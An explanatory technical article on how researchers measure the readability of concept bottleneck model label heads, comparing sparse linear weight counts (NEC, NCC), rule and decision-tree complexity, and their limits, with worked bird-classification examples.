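# Measuring how readable the label head of a concept bottleneck model is

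## Concept bottleneck models, their label heads and what it means to read one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. The concept encoder takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each concept on a fixed, named list. The label head then computes the label from those scores only. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current name and wrote it as ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the input, g the encoder and f the label head. Researchers were already using the idea by 2009 to recognise faces and animals from human-named attributes, but ordinary neural networks later overtook such models in accuracy.

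A concept bottleneck model predicts a label from concept scores, which a person can read to see what the model detected. Whether they can also follow how the model got from the scores to the label depends on the label head, which may be a table of weights, a set of rules, a decision tree or a small neural network. Researchers usually rate the head's readability with a count, such as the number of nonzero weights or the depth of the tree.

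### Bird species from plumage

The most familiar CBM classifies birds by species. Koh and colleagues trained it on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. The encoder is an image network that predicts the 112 concept scores. The label head is a single linear layer that turns them into 200 species scores, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. When the encoder and head were trained together, the model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts, and about 3% of its concept predictions were wrong.

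The original attribute labels in this dataset were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. All training images of a species therefore have the same concept labels, such as wing colour, and a head trained on them sees at most 200 distinct combinations of concepts. Rules and trees are easier to fit to these labels than to medical records, where two patients with the same diagnosis can have different signs.

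A person can also correct a concept by hand. If the encoder gives a high score to "red wing" and the wing is black, the user can overwrite the score, and the head computes a new label without retraining. Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts as a group, since anyone who sees a black wing knows the value of every wing-colour concept. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They call the result optimistic because they simulated the human expert with a program that never made mistakes.

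Their second case, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, used a three-layer neural network as its head. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Correction helped less when they replaced the network with a linear layer, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain why. So the head that is easier to read may not respond best to correction.

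### What a reader sees in each kind of head

A dense linear head has a weight for every pair of concept and species, or 22,400 weights in the bird case. Finding the label by hand would take only simple arithmetic, but too much of it for anyone to do in practice. A reader would have to multiply each concept score by its weights, add up the products for each species and find the largest of the 200 sums.

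A sparse linear head is the same table with most of the weights at exactly zero. With five nonzero weights per species, 1,000 nonzero weights remain and each species fits on one line. The average number of nonzero weights per class is called the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 CBM works, found that linear heads are by far the most common. Its table marks only six heads as symbolic, the group that includes rule heads. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) describes a two-layer neural network as a common choice too. The survey is the better guide to frequency, but it also lists small networks as the usual fallback when a linear head is too weak.

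A rule head gives each label one or more lists of conditions. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) prints a learned rule for the Laysan albatross with nine conditions outside brackets, including white underparts, a white throat, a black eye and a bill about as long as the head. More than twenty other concepts follow in brackets, apparently because the rule treats them as irrelevant. A reader who doesn't know this convention would have over thirty things to check instead of nine.

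A tree head is a series of tests, each of which compares one concept score with a threshold and branches left or right, until a leaf gives the label. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a tree head to choose a robot's next action. They argue that a path of conditions shows how concepts combine, whereas a linear head gives only weights that are the same for every input. For birds, Schwartz and colleagues report that a tree eight tests deep matches the accuracy of a CBM whose head is a network with 60,000 parameters. Eight is also the smallest depth at which a tree of yes-or-no tests can have a leaf for each of 200 species. But their tree reaches this accuracy by labelling 57% of the data itself and passing the rest to a black-box model that works directly from the input. For the data it passes on, a reader can see which path led to the hand-over but not why the black-box model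 chose the label.

A reader can't follow how a black-box head, usually a small neural network, computes a label, so researchers extract rules from it afterwards. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) extracts logic formulas over concepts, and its table of formulas from several methods shortens the longest ones with ellipses. The reader then studies a description of the head, which may give a different label from the head on some inputs.

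Heads of different kinds can compute the same function. For example, an invented head labels a bird "albatross" if it has a white belly and also has a hooked bill or grey wings, or both. Otherwise it labels the bird "other". Each concept counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent.

| Form | What the reader sees | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 × white belly + 1 × hooked bill + 1 × grey wings; albatross if the sum exceeds 2.5 | 3 nonzero weights |
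| Rules | White belly and hooked bill, or white belly and grey wings | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Tree | White belly? If no, other. If yes: hooked bill? If yes, albatross. If no: grey wings? If yes, albatross; if no, other. | 3 tests deep, 4 leaves |

### Simulation, verification and what-if questions

Readability here means how well a person can do three tasks with a label head. In simulation, the person works out what the head will predict from given concept values. In verification, the person checks whether a given prediction follows from those values. In a what-if question, the person works out whether changing one of the values would change the prediction. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used all three tasks in their experiments for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

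Suppose a bird has a white belly, a straight bill and grey wings. Simulating the linear form of the invented head gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the label is albatross. Verifying that label with the rules requires matching one rule, on belly and wings. If the wings are brown instead, the sum drops to 2, neither rule applies, and the label becomes "other".

Simulation and verification take nearly the same work when there are two labels, but with 200 species verification can take less. To verify "Laysan albatross" in a rule head, a reader checks only the rules for that species, provided that the rules of different species never apply to the same bird. In a linear head, the reader must still compare that species' score with the scores of the other 199, so checking the answer takes about as long as finding it.

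Researchers pose what-if questions in different ways. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask the person which change would produce a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people use an explanation of the original input to predict the output for an altered one. This is a severe test of any explanation that covers a single prediction. "White belly and grey wings, therefore albatross" is a complete reason for the bird above, but it doesn't tell the reader what the model would predict for a brown-winged bird with a hooked bill. Setting a score to zero can also mislead, because Knab and colleagues point out that in many CBMs a zero can mean weak evidence, evidence that the concept is absent, or not knowing.

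Task performance measures readability more reliably than users' opinions do. In the same 2020 experiments, users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them answer what-if questions. But the tasks are narrow. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) calls verification and what-if reasoning intrinsic tasks and separates them from extrinsic goals, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake. For example, a person may simulate a head perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong about albatrosses.

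All three tasks also assume that the concept scores mean what their names say, which leakage makes unsafe. Leakage is information about the label that concept scores carry beyond what the concept names mean. If the encoder tends to give "white belly" a score of 0.92 for one white-bellied species and 0.81 for another, a head can use that difference to separate the two, even though both bellies are white. Knab and colleagues state the ideal as conditional independence, y ⊥ x | c, which means that given the concepts c, the input x adds nothing about the label y. Leaky scores violate this condition. Continuous scores leave more room for leakage than yes-or-no ones, and so does training the encoder and head together, because the encoder is then rewarded for anything that helps predict the label. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that training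 the encoder separately, before the head, mitigates the problem. Training the head on true concept labels keeps it closest to human meanings but usually lowers accuracy, because the head then receives noisy predicted scores for the first time at test.

### How much of the head a person reads

A person may want to read the whole head, the part that concerns one class, or only what decided one prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim link global reading to scientific understanding and the search for bias, and per-example reading to justifying a particular decision, such as a refused loan. Per-class reading falls between the two, and its difficulty depends strongly on the form of the head. A linear head has one row of weights for each species, and a rule head has one set of rules for each. In a tree, several paths can lead to the same species, and the reader has to find them all.

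A label head can be long to read in full but short to follow for a single prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that the number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A tree with 256 leaves can need only eight tests for any one bird. Linear heads have no such built-in shortcut. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) counted the operations a person must perform and found that the count varies with the input for trees but stays fixed for logistic regression and neural networks. A CBM can shorten the arithmetic for any given image by making most concept scores zero, though the table of weights stays the same size. Knab and colleagues report few systematic comparisons between this approach and sparse weights.

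### Why researchers count instead of asking people

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that limited human capacity keeps the ambiguity to perhaps several orders of magnitude. On this view, no family of models is inherently readable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

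Testing people is the direct way to find out how readable a head is. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) use such tests to look for the model M that maximises p(X|M) · p(M), where the first factor measures how well M fits the data X and the second how interpretable it is. To estimate the second factor, they time how long people take to simulate the model's prediction for an input, subtract the average time from a fixed maximum, and average the result over a sample of inputs. Every model scored this way needs its own user study, and no one can run a study after each of the thousands of small adjustments that training a head can involve.

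A proxy for readability avoids this because it is computed from the model alone, without measurements with people. A computer can evaluate it immediately, so it can also be used in training. For example, a penalty on the size of weights pushes many of them to zero, and a cap on depth keeps a tree short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) "ensures" simulatability for its standard decision trees by limiting their depth. This assumes that people can simulate a tree if it is shallow enough, and capping the depth doesn't test that assumption. Lage, Ross and colleagues cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

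Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of interpretability by how closely they match real use. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task such as simulation. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy instead of people. They accept functionally-grounded evaluation for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical, but consider it most appropriate once human tests have validated the class of model or the penalty in question. If a paper reports only a count of weights or rules, its claim to readability depends on such human tests, which may not have been run.

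How useful a proxy is for a label head depends on whether it tracks what people can do and whether it treats different kinds of head alike. If it tracks what people can do, a head with a better count is easier to simulate, verify and question. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised the second problem in 2017, when they asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, meaning typical examples. The invented albatross head can be written as three weights, four conditions or three levels, and there is no agreed way to convert between counts of weights, conditions and levels.

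## Counting nonzero weights

Ordinary training leaves almost every weight in a linear head nonzero, so the head's NEC, its average number of nonzero weights per class, is close to the number of concepts. Lowering the NEC requires training that pushes weights to exactly zero.

### How training produces zeros

The usual method is the elastic net, a penalty on the size of the weights. Training minimises the classification error plus λ · R(W), where W is the table of weights and

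R(W) = (1 − α) · ½ · Σ w² + α · Σ |w|.

Both sums run over every weight w in the table. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The absolute-value part produces the zeros because its pull on a weight stays constant as the weight shrinks, so a weight that does little to reduce the error goes to exactly zero. The pull of the squared part fades as the weight shrinks, so on its own it would leave many small weights and hardly any exact zeros. But it gives the problem a single best solution and makes strongly correlated concepts enter the head together.

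In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) built GLM-SAGA, a solver that can train a linear layer with this penalty on datasets of more than a million images. They used it on the last layer of ordinary image and language networks, whose inputs are unnamed features, and CBM researchers later adopted it for label heads. The solver works through the training data in small batches. After each batch it adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. Any weight that would cross zero becomes exactly zero. If the fixed amount is 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.300 shrinks to about 0.290 and a weight of 0.007 becomes zero. Each adjustment is noisy because batches differ. GLM-SAGA reduces the noise by storing the latest error for every training example and using the average of these errors to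 correct each step. For a linear head, this requires storing only one number per example and class.

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the sparsity they want, so GLM-SAGA fits a series of heads, called the regularization path. It begins with a λ large enough to make every weight zero, lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, and starts each fit from the previous solution. The weights that become nonzero early in the path tend to be the most useful for accuracy. For 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, Wong and colleagues computed a path in 33 minutes on a GPU, while the standard solver took nearly 13 hours on a CPU.

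Someone then has to pick one head from the path. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest head within 5% of the best accuracy on held-out data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their sparse head classified 72.2% of test images correctly, against 74.0% for the dense one. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead chose λ so that each head had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Their label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and needs no human concept labels. They reported that decisions were still interpretable at this level and that accuracy remained good. At this level, a head for 200 bird species has between 5,000 and 7,000 nonzero weights.

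In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) fix the number of nonzero weights exactly. They fit heads at 50 values of λ, take the one whose count is closest to the target, and delete the smallest weights until the count matches. Deleting by size makes sense because they first standardise the concept scores, subtracting each concept's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts the weights on a common scale. But the remaining weights were trained together with the deleted ones, so the pruned head may not be the most accurate head of its size. They probably delete few weights, since they have 50 heads to choose from.

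### NEC and the budget of five

Srivastava and colleagues also introduced NEC, which they define as

NEC(W) = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}.

Here C is the number of classes, i runs over the classes and j over the concepts. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise.

They compare models at equal NEC because accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of concepts. Even random concepts can reach high accuracy if there are enough of them. ANEC-5 is a model's accuracy when its head has an NEC of 5, and ANEC-avg is the mean of its accuracies at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

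They say they chose a budget of 5 so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. That is plausible for a single class, but they introduced the number without citing an experiment on people, so it is better understood as a convention than as a measured limit. It is also five to seven times stricter than the 25 to 35 weights that Oikarinen and colleagues had called interpretable a year earlier, although the two papers share an author, Tsui-Wei Weng.

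The choice of budget has a large effect on the results. On the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy for the label-free CBM at its original 25 to 35 weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues measured 53.5% for the same model at five weights per class, and an ANEC-avg of 69.1%. Their own model, VLG-CBM, scored 75.8% on both measures, so additional weights improved its accuracy by almost nothing. VLG-CBM therefore leads by 22 points at a budget of five and by 7 points on average, but a user who is content with 30 weights per class would see little difference between the two models.

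An average over classes can also hide an uneven spread. Srivastava and colleagues examined two VLG-CBM heads with an NEC of 5, one for the 200 bird species and one for 365 kinds of scene. Most classes had around five nonzero weights, but a few had more. Because the average is fixed, extra weights for some classes mean fewer for others. If ten of the 200 species had 15 weights each, the other 190 would have about 4.5 on average. The classes with more weights may have more varied images, or just more images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, noticed that their skin-lesion model used a richer set of concepts for common moles than for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, and suggested that dataset imbalance could explain the difference.

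### Five per class, a thousand in the table

An NEC of 5 fairly describes the work of reading one line of the table. To learn what the model looks for in a Laysan albatross, for example, a person can read about five concepts and their weights. But simulating the model requires all 200 sums, which take about 1,000 multiplications. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same NEC means 5,000 multiplications.

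When concept scores are standardised, the reader can't skip absent concepts. A clearly absent concept scores below its average, so its standardised score is negative rather than zero, and it still changes the score of every class that gives it a nonzero weight. The reader could skip absent concepts if scores were binary, with zero meaning absent.

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) measures how many concepts affect the classification of a single image. It counts a concept as active for an image if the concept's value is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. In VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5, an average of 98.7% of concepts are active for a bird photograph, 63.3% for a scene and 70.2% for an ImageNet picture. The ImageNet figure is about 3,000 concepts per picture, although each class has an average of only five nonzero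 weights. In the label-free CBM, more than 90% of concepts are active on all three datasets.

Both numbers are correct because different classes use different concepts. A concept drops out of the head only if its weight is zero for every class. The ImageNet head has 5,000 nonzero weights and roughly 4,300 concepts, so most concepts get at least one. De Santis and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, which at an NEC of 5 still used 253 of its 278 concepts for birds and 2,343 of 2,648 for ImageNet.

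Schrodi and colleagues reduce the number of active concepts by adding a step before the head that keeps only the highest-scoring concepts for each image and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet this left an average of 42 of 3,000 concepts active, and accuracy was 79.3%, compared with the 78.8% they measured for VLG-CBM. On birds the model used about a third of its concepts and reached 75.0%, compared with 75.4% for VLG-CBM. Most of the active concepts in earlier models were therefore unnecessary for accuracy.

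But a count of active concepts leaves out the number of weights attached to each. If 42 active concepts had a nonzero weight for each of 1,000 classes, the reader would have to compute 42,000 products, compared with 5,000 for a head with an NEC of 5. The head in this model is sparse, so the true number is lower, but the count of 42 isn't enough to tell how much lower. The definition also includes concepts that matter only to classes with no chance of being predicted. This is reasonable for a person working by hand, who can rule out a class only by computing its score.

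NEC doesn't measure how many different concepts a reader has to learn. If a model has only five concepts and a dense head that gives each of them a weight for all 200 species, its NEC is 5 and its table has 1,000 weights, the same as a sparse head that draws on 253 concepts. A reader of the dense head has to learn only five concepts and look up five values per bird. In practice, though, such a head is close to useless. Srivastava and colleagues tested LM4CV, which works this way, and found an accuracy of 3.6% on birds at an NEC of 5. Five yes-or-no concepts have only 32 combinations. Real-valued scores can separate more species than that, but they evidently don't separate 200.

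What-if questions are easier to answer with the sparse head. In the bird model of De Santis and colleagues, 1,000 weights are spread over 253 concepts, so each concept affects about four species on average. Someone who already has the 200 sums and wants to know what would happen if the bird had no eye stripe needs to update only about four of them. In the dense head, which has the same NEC, changing one concept would alter all 200.

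### Counting contributions instead of weights

Another objection, from De Santis and colleagues, is that a fixed NEC allows fewer concepts when there are fewer classes, because the total number of nonzero weights is NEC times the number of classes. An NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts with three classes, and only five with two classes and a single output score. This may be too few if the images in a class vary a lot. For example, a pineapple can appear peeled or growing in a field, and the model needs concepts for both situations even though any one photograph shows only one of them.

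Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), is based on what each concept adds to a class score for a particular image. The absolute contribution of a concept is its score multiplied by its weight for the class, ignoring the sign. For one image and one class, sort these contributions from largest to smallest and add them up until they reach a set share τ of the total. NCC is the number of concepts this takes, averaged over all images and classes:

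NCC(τ) = (1/(N·C)) · Σₙ Σᵢ κₙᵢ.

Here n runs over the N images, i runs over the C classes as before, and κₙᵢ is the smallest number of top contributions that make up at least the share τ for image n and class i. De Santis and colleagues set the coverage level τ to 0.95.

Suppose a class has five nonzero weights and, for some image, the absolute contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under NEC the class counts as 5. The contributions add up to 10, so 95% coverage requires 9.5. The largest two add up to 9 and the largest three to 9.6, so under NCC the class counts as 3 for this image. At 90% coverage the count would be 2, and at 99% it would be 4.

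At full coverage, NCC equals NEC if no concept score is exactly zero, because every nonzero weight then contributes and all of them are needed to reach 100%. De Santis and colleagues consider this assumption safe because standardised scores are almost never exactly zero. It fails for models that switch concepts off, such as the one by Schrodi and colleagues. It would also fail for the concept scores that Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) feed to their linear head in *Discover-then-Name*, since their encoder sets most concepts to zero for any given image. In such models, NCC at full coverage is lower than NEC, because a concept with a score of zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

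For the same head, NCC at 95% can't be higher than NEC and is usually lower, so a budget of NCC = 5 leaves room for more weights than NEC = 5. De Santis and colleagues trained their model under both budgets. With NCC, the seven-class skin-lesion model used 47 concepts instead of 29, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.8%. On birds and ImageNet, the gain was only about one point. This fits their argument that NEC is most restrictive when there are few classes, but the evidence is weaker than these gains suggest because common moles dominate the skin-lesion images. On balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, the skin-lesion gain was 1.2 points, about the same as the gain on birds.

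NCC measures the length of an explanation that a computer has already prepared. A person can read three concepts and see that they make up most of a class score, but finding those three requires calculating and sorting all the contributions. Simulating the head by hand still requires every nonzero weight. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can also be averaged over predicted classes only, which is closer to what a user reads, since explanations normally cover the predicted class.

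Ignoring the sign is also a problem because contributions can cancel out. Take an image with contributions of +5, −4.6, +0.3 and +0.1 to some class. The absolute values again add up to 10, and the two largest reach 96%, so NCC counts two concepts. Those two sum to 0.4, but the class score is 0.8, so half of the score comes from the two concepts that NCC leaves out. If a rival class scored 0.6, a reader who saw only the two main concepts would predict the wrong label. Trimming a dense head to a few top concepts carries a related risk, since it can change many of the head's decisions.

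A low count isn't always desirable. A head that puts 95% of every score on one concept would have an NCC of 1, but a single error in that concept could change the prediction. In early experiments, Schrodi and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on a single concept, so they randomly switched off concepts during training to spread decisions over more of them. They found that this could also improve accuracy.

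### What a count of weights leaves out

NEC counts nonzero weights regardless of their size. Srivastava and colleagues show VLG-CBM's explanation for a photograph of a bobolink, a North American songbird. A black V on the back contributes 4.30 and a black and white striped head 1.94, together about 94% of the total. The next three concepts contribute 0.27, 0.07 and 0.01, and the remaining concepts add 0.03. Since concepts beyond the first five contribute, this species has more than five nonzero weights, which is above the average. Neither NEC nor NCC includes the bias, a constant that a linear head adds to each class score. With 200 species, a person needs another 200 numbers to simulate the head.

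The counts also don't reflect what kind of arithmetic a head requires. The invented albatross head in the previous section had weights of 2, 1 and 1, and its concepts were either present or absent, so a reader could add up the total mentally. In a trained head, the reader might have to multiply a weight of 0.83 by a score of 1.37, meaning 1.37 standard deviations above the concept's average over the training images. A person can see in a photograph whether a bird has a white belly but can't read a score of 1.37 from it. A head with three such weights has the same NEC as a three-weight head that uses only small whole numbers.

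Signs cause more confusion, because both the concept score and the weight can be negative. If an image scores below average on "red crest" and the weight for goldfinch is negative, the product is positive, so the missing crest counts as evidence for a goldfinch. CBM researchers usually print this as "NOT red crest", but the meaning of "NOT" can vary even within one paper. De Santis and colleagues use it for a negative weight in their diagrams of whole classes and for a negative concept score in their explanations of single images. The table applies both conventions to the invented crest example.

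| Score for "red crest" | Weight for the class | Effect on the class score | Label in the class diagram | Label in the image explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Positive | Raises it | red crest | red crest |
| Above average | Negative | Lowers it | NOT red crest | red crest |
| Below average | Positive | Lowers it | red crest | NOT red crest |
| Below average | Negative | Raises it | NOT red crest | NOT red crest |

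The two labels disagree whenever the concept counts against the class. A below-average score also does not necessarily mean the concept is absent. If nearly every bird in the training data has a clearly visible beak, a photograph with a partly hidden beak could produce "NOT beak".

Negative reasons are common in some models and rare in others. Srivastava and colleagues looked at the five largest contributions to each prediction on the bird dataset, 28,950 reasons for each model, and counted how many relied on a negative concept score. They found 162 (0.56%) in VLG-CBM and 6,687 (23.10%) in the label-free CBM. A smaller budget doesn't necessarily remove them. In one of their examples, the label-free CBM with an NEC of 5 gives five reasons for its prediction, and four of them begin with "NOT". So two heads can have the same NEC even if one relies mostly on concepts present in the picture and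 the other mostly on concepts that are absent.

VLG-CBM's low share of negative reasons may come partly from how it gets its concept labels. An object detector marks the concepts in the training images, but in each image it searches only for the concepts that a language model proposed for that species. De Santis and colleagues built a version in which the detector searches every image for every concept. In the explanation they show for a great grey shrike, the four largest contributions are all negative reasons, including "NOT large black spider". One image is weak evidence, but it suggests that the share of negative reasons depends on the concept encoder as well as the head.

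Correlated concepts can make the count misleadingly high or low. One of the label-free CBM's explanations includes both "NOT white and black coloration" and "NOT a black and white color scheme" among its top five reasons, although the method filters out concepts with very similar names. These count as two concepts but give the reader the same information. The squared part of the elastic net encourages such pairs because it tends to bring correlated concepts into the head together. It has little influence at α = 0.99, the setting used by both Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues. There the absolute-value part dominates and may keep only one concept from a correlated group. The head then looks simpler, but a reader can't tell that another concept would have worked almost as well. Correlation also makes what-if questions less realistic. Changing "black wing" without changing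 "black back" may describe a bird that hardly exists, and the head will still give it a label.

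## Counting rules and the conditions in them

Each condition in a rule head is a literal, which requires one concept to be present or absent. A rule joins its literals with "and", and a set of rules joined by "or" is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", so the invented albatross head is (white belly ∧ hooked bill) ∨ (white belly ∧ grey wings). DNF can express any function of yes-or-no concepts, so it can serve as a common form for comparing different kinds of heads.

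The "complexity" of a rule head can mean the number of rules, the average number of literals per rule, the total number of literals or the number of distinct concepts. The table gives all four counts for three invented heads, each recognising one species.

| Head | Formula | Rules | Literals per rule | Total literals | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of | white belly ∧ hooked bill ∧ grey wings | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
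| Exactly one of | (crest ∧ ¬striped back) ∨ (striped back ∧ ¬crest) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Any of | red wing ∨ blue crown ∨ forked tail ∨ yellow bill | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The "all of" head has the fewest rules and the fewest literals, the "exactly one of" head uses the fewest concepts, and the "any of" head has the shortest rules. Which count matters depends on the task. To confirm that a bird belongs to the species, a reader needs to find only one rule that applies, so rule length matters most. Ruling the species out requires finding a failed literal in every rule, so the number of rules matters more. The number of distinct concepts is the number of features to look for in the photograph.

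### From an entropy-based network to rules

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* gives a full procedure for turning a neural label head into DNF. Each class has its own small network, and the procedure begins by finding out which concepts that network relies on. For each concept j, it adds up the absolute weights that connect the concept to the network's first layer, which gives a score γⱼ. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1:

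αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how unevenly the shares are spread across the concepts, and a low value gives most of the share to the top few. Training also adds a penalty of λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has the entire share. The network divides every share by the largest one and multiplies each concept's score by the result, so the top concept keeps its full score and the scores of concepts with very small shares shrink almost to zero.

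A concept can appear in the rules only if its rescaled share is at least 0.5. The rescaled share equals exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), so γⱼ must be within τ · ln 2 of the highest score. This margin is about 0.49 at τ = 0.7, the setting for birds, and about 3.5 at τ = 5, the setting for handwritten digits. The choice of temperature therefore partly controls how many concepts the rules mention.

The procedure next rounds the concept scores and the network's output to yes or no, with 0.5 or higher counting as yes. For every training example that the network assigns to the class, the procedure writes a rule that lists each selected concept as present or absent. It ranks these rules by how many examples they cover and joins them with "or", one at a time, as long as the formula's accuracy on held-out data improves.

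The formula can still contain needless literals, so the paper recommends a simplifier such as the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges rules that differ in a single literal. For example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) becomes "nose". In the invented albatross head, three combinations lead to "albatross": a white belly with only a hooked bill, only grey wings, or both. Each gives a rule with all three concepts, so the unsimplified formula has three rules and nine literals. Merging reduces it to two rules and four literals without changing any prediction.

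The rules approximate the network. They leave out the exact concept scores and the small remaining influence of the concepts that were not selected, so their fidelity has to be measured separately.

### How long the extracted rules are

The paper defines complexity as the number of terms in the whole DNF formula, but the caption of its results table defines it as the number in each conjunction, or rule. The reported figures are total literals per class, since the formula for even digits in the digit task has five rules of ten literals each and a reported complexity of 50.

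The comparison includes decision trees, Bayesian rule lists and ψ networks. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules chosen by a statistical search. A ψ network is an earlier neural design that removes most weights so that people can read each unit as a logical formula. The first two tasks in the table are predicting whether an intensive-care patient recovers and whether a country is an electoral democracy. Each cell gives the average number of literals per class, followed by the rules' error in brackets. The error is 100% minus the average F1 score, which is high only if the rules for a class cover most of its members and few non-members.

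| Task | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 3.5 (33.1%) | 66.6 (30.9%) | 57.7 (29.4%) | 20.6 (50.5%) |
| Democracy | 3.1 (10.1%) | 30.2 (14.6%) | 145.7 (8.8%) | 5.4 (32.9%) |
| Odd or even digit | 50.0 (0.4%) | 47.5 (0.3%) | 1,352.3 (0.2%) | 96.9 (34.4%) |
| Bird species | 3.7 (4.8%) | 45.9 (10.6%) | 8.9 (4.0%) | 16.0 (23.9%) |

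The entropy-based network has the shortest rules on three of the four tasks, while the Bayesian rule lists have the lowest error on all four. On birds, the lists need about five more literals per species and reduce the error by less than one point. They also took about 74 hours to train and extract, compared with under three minutes for the entropy-based network.

Like NEC, these figures are per class. The bird rules average 3.7 literals for each of 200 species, or about 750 in total, while a linear head with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 weights.

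Small differences in these counts mean little. In a separate test of settings on the democracy task, *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* reports an average complexity of 1.6 with the same temperature and penalty that gave 3.1 in the main comparison. Across all twelve settings in that test, complexity ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 and rule accuracy from about 86% to 90%.

The paper also marks a complexity of about nine as the most that laypeople can handle. It bases this limit on research into short-term memory, including George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two", rather than on tests with logical formulas. By this standard, the 50-literal formula for even digits is far too complex, although anyone who knows which digits are even can see what it means.

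### Simplifiers and connectives

The even-digit formula is long because each of its rules says that one even digit is present and that the other nine digits are absent. Each picture shows exactly one digit, so the nine absences add nothing. "Zero or two or four or six or eight" would give the same labels with five rules of one literal each. A single rule with five literals, "not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine", would also give the same labels. A simplifier can find these versions only if someone specifies which combinations of concepts never occur. The paper gives the correct answer as five digits joined by "exclusive or", which DNF doesn't allow, and this version has a tenth as many literals as the long formula.

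Differences in simplification may also explain part of the decision trees' poor results. Converting a tree to DNF produces one rule for every path that ends in the class. The tree formula printed for intensive care begins with two rules of five literals each. They share four literals and differ only in the last, which requires a certain treatment-day concept to be below 0.5 in one rule and above 0.5 in the other. A single rule with the four shared literals would therefore replace both. If the published count of 66.6 comes from formulas like this one, the comparison with 3.5 partly reflects which formulas were simplified.

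Literals can also differ in how easy they are to check. One tree condition in the digit task requires the score for "nine" to be below 0.0000197. It counts as one literal, just like "white belly", but nobody can check it by looking at the picture.

The choice of connectives matters most for conditions that involve counting. "At least two of white belly, hooked bill and grey wings" is one short statement if the language allows "at least". In DNF it takes three rules, one for each pair, with six literals in total. In general, "at least k of n" requires a DNF rule for every choice of k concepts out of n. "At least five of ten" therefore takes 252 rules and 1,260 literals, and no simplifier can remove any of them. A linear head can express the same condition with ten weights of 1 and a threshold of 4.5.

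### Rule lists and rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no order, so a reader can understand each one on its own. If a bird satisfies "white belly and hooked bill", the set classifies it as an albatross, whatever the other albatross rules require. But rules for different classes can apply to the same input, and the head then needs a way to choose between them.

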